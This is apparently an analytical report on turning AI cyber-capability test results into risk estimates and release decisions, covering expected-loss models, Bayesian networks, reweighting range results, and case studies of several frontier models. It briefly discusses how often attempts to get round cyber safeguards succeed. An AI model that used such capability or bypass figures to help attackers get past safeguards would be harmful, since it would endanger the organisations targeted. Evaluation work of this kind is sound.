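Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that range results help to predict attacks. If they do, the chance of a visible rise in attacks within eight months of the first completed range might be 80%. If they don't, it might still be 50%, given the free tool, the low prices and the heightened attention. The rise seen in the autumn should then increase the evaluator's confidence from 50% to about 62%. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible set gives a modest increase, because one rise with several possible causes is weak evidence for any one of them.

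An experiment could separate two of the causes, the release of the new tool in July and progress in models. Evaluators could run an open-weight model from 2025 and one from mid-2026 in a closed, weakly defended range, each with both an older harness and the kind of tool that appeared in July. If the old model does nearly as well as the new one with the new tool, the tool's release explains more of what happened in the autumn than progress in models does. If only the new model succeeds, the capability tests were measuring something that attackers needed. Investigators would still have to establish which models the attackers were using, because the NCSC's description, "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", doesn't identify them.

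## Estimating harm from a test result

Incident records can't yet show how much damage follows from a given score, so a developer who wants an estimate before release has to build one from parts. The usual starting point is a product of four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

A cyber test bears most directly on the chance of success, but AI can change all four factors. If a model lets every attacker make twice as many attempts, the expected loss doubles even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

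Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated these factors for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They describe their work, led by the research group SaferAI, as one of the first systematic attempts to do so.

### The loss without AI

Each of the nine risk models combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They range from amateurs diverting a small firm's payments to a state stealing designs from a weapons maker. The researchers chose combinations that were realistic and mostly common in the past, and left out any where they expected AI to help little. The nine are therefore not a fair sample of cyberattacks, and the number that show uplift depends partly on this selection.

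Every risk model starts from a baseline, the expected loss if attackers had no useful AI. The example published in full concerns gangs of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, lock their data and threaten to publish it:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To arrive at ten gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out extortion attacks, assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size, and then estimated what share attack firms like these in the way the scenario describes. They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs. Each successful attack costs about $650,000 in recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each.

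An attack must succeed at all nine stages, and the 6.4% is the product of the experts' estimates for each. Each estimate is the chance of success at that stage if the attack has got that far. They range from 50% for running the attackers' programs on the victim's machines to 90% for collecting the data. Because the estimates are multiplied, small changes to all of them have a large combined effect. If AI raised the chance at every stage by a tenth, for instance from 50% to 55%, the chance of a complete attack would rise from 6.4% to 15%. If the experts had set every estimate a tenth too high, the 6.4% would be too high by the same factor.

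A specialist reviewed each baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report a check on one reviewer in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read them carefully, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

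### From a benchmark score to each factor

To account for AI, the researchers needed to know how each factor changes as models improve. They considered about two dozen benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses flaws from real software, which the researchers ranked by difficulty with the help of a language model.

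No data connect a score on either benchmark to quantities such as the number of extortion gangs, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements from specialists. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. For each of ten factors, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI model that could reliably solve tasks up to that difficulty but no harder, and estimated the factor's value if the gangs had full access to the model.

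Each expert first worked alone and gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasons online and revised their estimates alone, and the researchers combined the results. During the discussion, experts raised limits that no benchmark measures. Some argued that the main barrier to joining an extortion operation isn't technical, since one operation had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

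Murray and colleagues are frank about how well the benchmarks fit the factors:

| Factor | Benchmark | The researchers' view of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining entry | BountyBench | Includes tasks of this kind |
| Running programs on the victim's machines | BountyBench | Realistic environment |
| Gaining greater privileges | BountyBench | Includes tasks aimed at this |
| Moving to other machines | Cybench | Neither benchmark is ideal; a few tasks involve several servers |
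| Locking the data | Cybench | Cryptography tasks are relevant |
| Getting the victim to pay | Cybench | Neither benchmark is ideal |
| Number of gangs, and attempts per gang | BountyBench | Indirect, through success at the early stages |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Indirect, through the quality of the encryption |
| Size of the ransom | Cybench | Probably little connection to either benchmark |

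The benchmarks provide fairly direct evidence on four of the ten factors. They cover movement between machines poorly, but it is central to AISI's ranges, so a range result could replace one of the weaker estimates.

The method also wrongly assumes that AI models master tasks in order of difficulty. The best system with published BountyBench results had found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the researchers' ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore describe an imaginary model that may be more or less dangerous than the real one.

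### The tentative results

The nine experts worked on only one risk model, the extortion of smaller firms. For the other risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

On the risk model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The results for the other eight risk models may therefore be too low.

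The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses. This is better than multiplying the most likely values, as in the $102 million baseline, because several of the ranges are lopsided. For example, the most likely number of gangs is ten, but the true number could be anywhere from one to 40, so the average is higher than ten.

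With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most in the model of amateurs sending deceptive messages. It rose further if the AI could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases across all nine, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

The expected loss fell for espionage by a leading state and for extortion of large companies. The simulated experts thought the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider them more useful for comparing risks, but the two falls suggest that even the comparisons need care.

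The ranges are very wide. For the extortion of smaller firms, the simulated experts' figures imply a yearly loss of between $9 million and $1.7 billion, with a peak at $103 million. The peak is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the peak is the most common result of a simulation and the baseline is a product of most likely values.

The results leave out safeguards and any response by defenders, which probably makes them too high. They also handle rare, catastrophic attacks poorly, which could make them too low. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so the estimates for a model that solves every task are probably closer to the current level of risk. The method gives no estimates beyond that point, because a model can't score more than 100%.

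### A network that includes defences

The University of California, Berkeley white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set and monitor risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, and their probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. When new evidence changes one variable, a program recalculates the others.

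Murray and colleagues also represent their risk models as Bayesian networks, but theirs are simpler and run in one direction, from a benchmark score to a loss in dollars. Jackson and colleagues want the probability that a risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable". They also want to reason backwards, by assuming the risk has become intolerable and finding which changes would most likely have caused it. Murray and colleagues say their networks can't answer arbitrary questions of this kind.

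The Berkeley proposal also includes defences as variables. Its illustrative network estimates whether an employee opens a malicious email, based partly on how well AI writes and partly on how well filters work. In an experiment cited in the paper, people clicked on 54% of personalised messages produced with AI, compared with 12% of ordinary ones, and a language model detected 97.25% of malicious messages with no false alarms. If a company's filter stopped 80% of messages of either kind, employees would click on about 11% of the AI messages sent and 2.4% of the ordinary ones. If the filter worked as well as the language model, they would click on only about 1.5% of the AI messages. A network without defences would leave out this reduction, although real attackers would also adapt their messages to the new filter.

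The Berkeley network is only a sketch, unlike the nine risk models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities, a step Murray and colleagues left to expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether a finished network predicts later incidents from earlier data. Even a network that passed couldn't determine how much risk is intolerable, which they regard as a question for society.

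### Reweighting to other targets

Either approach needs a chance of success against the targets that attackers actually choose, while a cyber range provides one for a network that its builders chose. An evaluator with results from several kinds of network can reweight them. Pollsters do the same when a sample contains too many pensioners. They work out the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of the electorate. For cyberattacks, the calculation is:

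overall success rate = sum over all types of (share of targets of that type × success rate against that type)

In this invented example, a model has attacked three types of network:

| Type of network | Share of targets | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Endpoint protection only | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Responding security team | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
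| All targets | 100% | | 0.54 |

A developer who had tested only the undefended range would have reported 0.9. The model's rate against this mix of targets is 0.54.

The shares have to be shares of attempted attacks, not of all companies. If attackers prefer easy targets and make 60% of their attempts against undefended networks, 35% against those with endpoint protection and 5% against those with a responding team, the rate rises to 0.72.

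Reweighting by type of defence is valid only if, within each type, any other feature that affects success is equally common in the tested and real networks. Suppose that all the tested networks with endpoint protection had current software, but half of the real ones do not, and that the model succeeds against 80% of those outdated networks. Its true success rate against networks with endpoint protection is then 0.65, and its overall rate is about 0.62. The evaluator could fix this by also weighting on whether software is current, but would then have to test six types of network instead of three.

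Reweighting also cannot replace a missing test. If nobody had tested the model against a responding team, its success rate there could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.72.

### Which input matters most

If each success rate in the example came from ten attempts, sampling error alone would leave a lot of uncertainty. The table changes one rate at a time and keeps the others fixed.

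| Success rate that changes | Its 95% interval | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended (9 of 10) | 0.56 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Endpoint protection (5 of 10) | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.38 to 0.70 |
| Responding team (1 of 10) | 0.00 to 0.45 | 0.52 to 0.61 |

The success rate against endpoint protection adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of the overall success rate, because half of the targets have it and a result of five in ten leaves the widest interval. An evaluator who wanted a better overall estimate should therefore do the next runs against targets that have it.

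The answer changes if the evaluator wants to estimate losses. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and a success costs $0.1 million at an undefended company, $0.5 million at one with endpoint protection and $5 million at one with a security team. The last figure is highest because companies with security teams tend to be large. The expected losses are $27 million, $125 million and $100 million, or $252 million in total. Companies with security teams suffer 20 of the 540 successful attacks but 40% of the loss. Raising the success rate by 0.1 would add $3 million for undefended companies, $25 million for those with endpoint protection and $100 million for those with a security team. The loss estimate therefore depends most on the success rate against companies with security teams, which a range without defenders can't measure.

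The evaluator also has to calculate the loss for each type of target before adding the losses up. Multiplying the 540 successes by the average loss across all targets, $1.28 million, would give $691 million, which is too high because the targets with the largest potential losses are the hardest to break into.

The number of attempts could matter more than any of the success rates. If it might be anywhere from 300 to 3,000, the loss could be anywhere from $76 million to $756 million, and cyber range tests cannot reduce that uncertainty. But success rates can be just as uncertain. In the simulated results for the extortion of smaller firms, the chance of success varied 34-fold, from 0.4% to 15%, while the number of gangs varied 16-fold and the attempts per gang eightfold. By another measure, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better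 tests would reduce only part of it.

### False precision

A critic could object that these calculations present guesses as measurements. Reporting "$102 million" implies knowledge to the nearest million, when the number of gangs could be 1 or 40. Running a simulation 100,000 times adds no information about gangs. Agreement between experts is not evidence of accuracy either, since they may all have read the same reports, and the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did.

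Jackson and colleagues argue that probability distributions avoid the false precision of single figures. Distributions help, but they can also be too narrow. If the nine experts judged their own uncertainty well, estimates further from the group's average should have come with wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts apparently did not judge their uncertainty well.

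A decision made without numbers depends on the same assumptions as a numerical estimate but leaves them unstated. In the invented example, only 20% of targets have a security team. A developer who restricts the model because it scored 0.9 on an undefended range is assuming that every target is undefended, while one who releases it because "real companies have security teams" is assuming that every target has one. Both have estimated the success rate, but nobody can correct their estimates because they haven't written them down.

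Murray and colleagues add in the companion paper that numerical estimates show where experts disagree and can be proven wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, researchers can investigate why.

This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but not for trusting them. An evaluator can limit the false precision by reporting "about half, plausibly 0.4 to 0.7" instead of 0.54, and by stating where each input came from. In the example, the success rates would come from tests, and the shares and losses could come from a survey of companies and from insurance claims, respectively, but the 1,000 attempts would still be mostly a guess.

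## Using the evidence in a release decision

A developer can usually release a model to everyone, release it with stronger refusals, release it only to vetted customers, or withhold it. The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. How much a test result should change the developer's estimate of that likelihood depends on how often the test is wrong.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

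Suppose a model is "dangerous" if it can take over a defended company network, and that before testing, a developer estimates from the model's predecessor that the new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, and how they would change if the test detected only 60% of the dangerous ones.

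| | Flagged (90% detection) | Cleared (90% detection) | Flagged (60% detection) | Cleared (60% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dangerous models | 180 | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| 800 safe models | 240 | 560 | 240 | 560 |
| Chance that a model with this result is dangerous | 43% | 3% | 33% | 12.5% |

A weak harness, a small token budget or poor realism could reduce detection to 60%. The developer would see the same result, a failed attack, but the remaining chance of danger would be almost four times as high.

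Even with 90% detection, a flagged model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. The test is good at ruling out danger but poor at confirming it, as one would expect of a range that is easier to attack than a real company. To confirm danger, the developer needs a test that almost never flags safe models. Suppose a stricter test detects 60% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. A model flagged by both tests has a 90% chance of being dangerous. A model flagged by only the first still has a 24% chance, so not being flagged by the stricter test is not enough to show that it is safe.

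GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardened range, but Irregular found that it could solve 34 of 226 challenges on real software and devices. A developer reassured by the Zero Energy failures would have missed this capability.

Detection rates are hard to establish because testers need models they already know to be dangerous, and few exist. If a test flagged nine out of ten such models, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to distinguish between the two versions of the test in the table.

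The starting estimate matters as much as the quality of the test. If the developer begins with a 60% chance of danger, perhaps because a rival's similar model has already proved dangerous, a negative result from the better test still leaves an 18% chance. That is higher than the chance left by a negative result from the weaker test when the starting estimate is 20%. Rapid progress raises the starting estimate, so a negative result that was once reassuring enough no longer is, even if the tests are as good as before.

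A second test can help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several evaluations together to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, though it says nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. Two negative results from separate tests with 90% detection would reduce the 20% chance to 0.5% if the tests miss different models. If both tests give the same wrong answers because they use the same poor harness, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 3%.

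### Setting the standard by the cost of each error

How low the chance of danger must be depends on what the two errors cost. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of false reassurance, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Restricting is cheaper when

p > 1 ÷ (1 + R)

where R is the cost of false reassurance divided by the cost of a false alarm. The table applies this rule to the two negative results.

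| False reassurance costs | Restrict if the chance of danger exceeds | After a negative result with 90% detection | After a negative result with 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 25% | Release | Release |
| 10 times as much | 9% | Release | Restrict |
| 50 times as much | 2% | Restrict | Restrict |

The quality of the test changes the decision only when R is between 7 and 28, as in the middle row. When R is 10, the developer should release after a negative result only if the detection rate is above 72%. An evaluator who can't tell whether the rate is 60% or 90% therefore hasn't given the developer enough information to decide.

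In the bottom row, neither result from this test could justify a release, so the developer needs further evidence, such as a second, independent test. In the top row, the developer would have released the model without testing, because 20% is below 25%. Testing is still worthwhile, because a positive result would raise the chance above 25% and lead to a restriction.

Nobody can measure R precisely, and people will disagree about its value. But any decision to release or restrict a model based on a given test result implies a range of values for R. If a developer states the range it assumes, critics can dispute it.

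The developer can also change R. If vetted defenders keep access to a restricted model, a false alarm does less harm. Halving that harm would raise R from 10 to 20 and lower the cut-off from 9% to 5%, so a developer with a good access programme should restrict on weaker evidence. Safeguards that halved the damage a dangerous model would do after release would lower R from 10 to 5 and raise the cut-off to 17%, so the developer could release even after the weaker test.

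The developer would need evidence that the safeguards halve the damage. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't directly measure damage. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so the attacker's true chance of success could be much higher or lower.

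### Two findings about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Irregular reported that the abilities it had observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successfully attacking "fully hardened targets". In December AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. A developer or customer who read both reports could reasonably wonder which to believe.

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
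| Target | 226 challenges on real software and devices | One simulated company network |
| Protection | Mostly the products' normal protections | Many standard defences, with some protections off, updates missing and a faulty router |
| Starting position | Set separately for each challenge | The equivalent of a foothold |
| Budget | Not stated | Median successful run of 42.6 hours, costing $429 |
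| Result | 86 of 226 solved, none at the highest difficulty level | 11 of 11 completed runs succeeded |

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened". It probably means the hardest challenges, classed as "Elite", but Irregular doesn't say how many there were, so a model's failure to solve any of them may be weak evidence. The difficulty levels are predictions, and the models' scores didn't fully match them. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

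The targets also differ in a more basic way. To solve one of Irregular's challenges, a model has to defeat the protections of a particular product, which its maker and outside researchers may have scrutinized for years. A company network contains many products, and its administrators can make mistakes when setting up and connecting them. An attacker needs only one workable route, so a network of well-protected products can still be open to attack.

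Budgets may explain part of the difference. If AISI had stopped each run at 42 hours, it would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures. Outsiders don't know Irregular's limits, so they can't tell whether a longer run would have solved an Elite challenge.

The two findings therefore don't conflict. Irregular observed no success against one kind of hardened target, and AISI observed repeated success against another. Shortening Irregular's finding to "GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets" would create a conflict, but Irregular did not write that. Its overall assessment was that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

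OpenAI's threshold for its highest risk level, "Critical", shows why the difference matters. As the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, a model can qualify either by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real world critical systems" or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Irregular's results bear mainly on the first criterion and AISI's on the second, so failing the Elite challenges could not keep a model below the threshold if it succeeded on Zero Energy. According to Thesis9, AISI says its results support the "Critical" rating and cites the second criterion. The industry has no agreed standard for "hardened", so the threshold doesn't settle whether a network with Zero Energy's faults counts as hardened.

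Irregular also tested the models on evading detection, which Zero Energy left out. On these short tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far better at most other things. If this holds in longer attacks, Astra's advantage over Sol against a company with an alert security team would be smaller than the Zero Energy results suggest. The most useful next test would be to run both models on a repaired Zero Energy with defenders present.

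### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the organisations as a few major technology companies. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

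Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* adds that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Outside evidence was less clear at first. AISI's tests did not establish whether the model could attack well-defended networks, which led Quinn, a journalist, to write that it was too early to judge the threat.

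That uncertainty was a reason to restrict the model. A developer planning a general release needs evidence that rules out danger, and AISI's result did not provide it.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks supports the claim that Mythos Preview was a jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index mostly measures how well a model can attack a flaw that someone has already described to it, and one of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump is run with standard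 protections switched off. The index is therefore much weaker evidence about attacks on whole companies.

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives their average scores on AISI's expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. Epoch AI explains that some of these comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger version. AISI's first results appear to describe the weaker version, because the later one completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower. If so, anyone who judged the restriction by those results was judging a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic had restricted.

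**Finding flaws.** This claim remained unproven. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for the model, so people were searching much harder, and an older model with the same money might also have found many of these flaws. When Mythos examined curl, which had already been heavily checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

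Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious. Researchers could test this by giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then having experts check the findings without knowing which model produced them.

**The danger of a general release.** Epoch AI expects that wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. This is plausible, but the benchmarks can't confirm it because they don't measure whether attackers would adopt the model. The sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe is also weak, because GPT-5.5 was less capable than the model version Anthropic restricted and attackers need time to adopt a new model.

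The restriction was reasonable on the evidence available in April. It could be reversed, and it left some important defenders with access, which reduced the harm from a false alarm. The doubt about finding flaws only slightly weakens the case, because attackers can do great damage with known flaws that companies have not repaired, as the attacks of autumn 2026 showed. The stronger criticism is that smaller defenders, such as hospitals, did not get the model. The restriction's benefit was also temporary. Epoch AI lists a score of 29.2% for Mythos Preview on Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whole attacks. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59% by September.

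### What a usable report contains

Both cases caused confusion because readers lacked basic facts, such as the budget, the version or the meaning of "hardened". A report needs six items to be usable in a release decision. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example because it ran from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched the model.

| Item | What to state | Example: GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
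|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that further runs could contradict | With safeguards off, it gains control of the research systems in at least 74% of further attempts |
| Conditions | Version, harness, budget, starting access, dates and every run, including discarded ones | Pre-release version; no internet; the equivalent of a foothold; 12 runs, all successful |
| Known differences | Each difference from the real setting, and whether it overstates or understates the danger | No security team: overstates. No human helper: understates. No cloud services: unclear |
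| Untested assumptions | Whatever the decision relies on but nobody has checked | Other hardened networks also have openings; the model could stay unnoticed; the public version's safeguards work |
| Expiry date | When readers should stop relying on the result | Mid-March 2027 |
| Retest triggers | Events that reopen the question sooner | A repaired range, new safeguards or wider access |

The mid-March date is four months after the launch, which is the short end of the lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models. After that, attackers may have an equally capable model from elsewhere, in which case restricting this one would prevent less harm. The lag may not hold for the newest models, so the date is a reminder to check again.

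A claim that no available model can do something needs a different calculation. If the best model manages attacks that would take an expert 3 hours, and the developer considers 12 hours dangerous, the claim will last for two doublings:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(dangerous length ÷ current length)

With AISI's November 2025 doubling time of 8 months, the claim would remain valid for 16 months. With its revised figure of 4.7 months, the claim would remain valid for about nine, so a report written in November would have had an expiry date more than six months too late. Using the fastest recent estimate and then shortening the resulting period is safer.

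Some events should bring a retest forward:

- **A new version of the model.** Mythos Preview's results changed a good deal between two versions with the same name.
- **A better harness or a larger budget.** This matters most for negative results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy.
- **A change in safeguards or access.** OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses less to a smaller group of approved security users, Thesis9 reports. Extending that version to more customers would change who could misuse it, even though its capability stayed the same.
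- **An equally capable model elsewhere.** The test result would still be correct, but the reason for restricting the model would be weaker.
- **An incident that the report implied was unlikely.** An intrusion at a company with a security team, for example, would require a fresh look at any claim that such teams stop the model.
- **A fault in the test.** Results from the next version of Zero Energy should replace the current claim, because they could show for the first time whether the model can break in without a head start.
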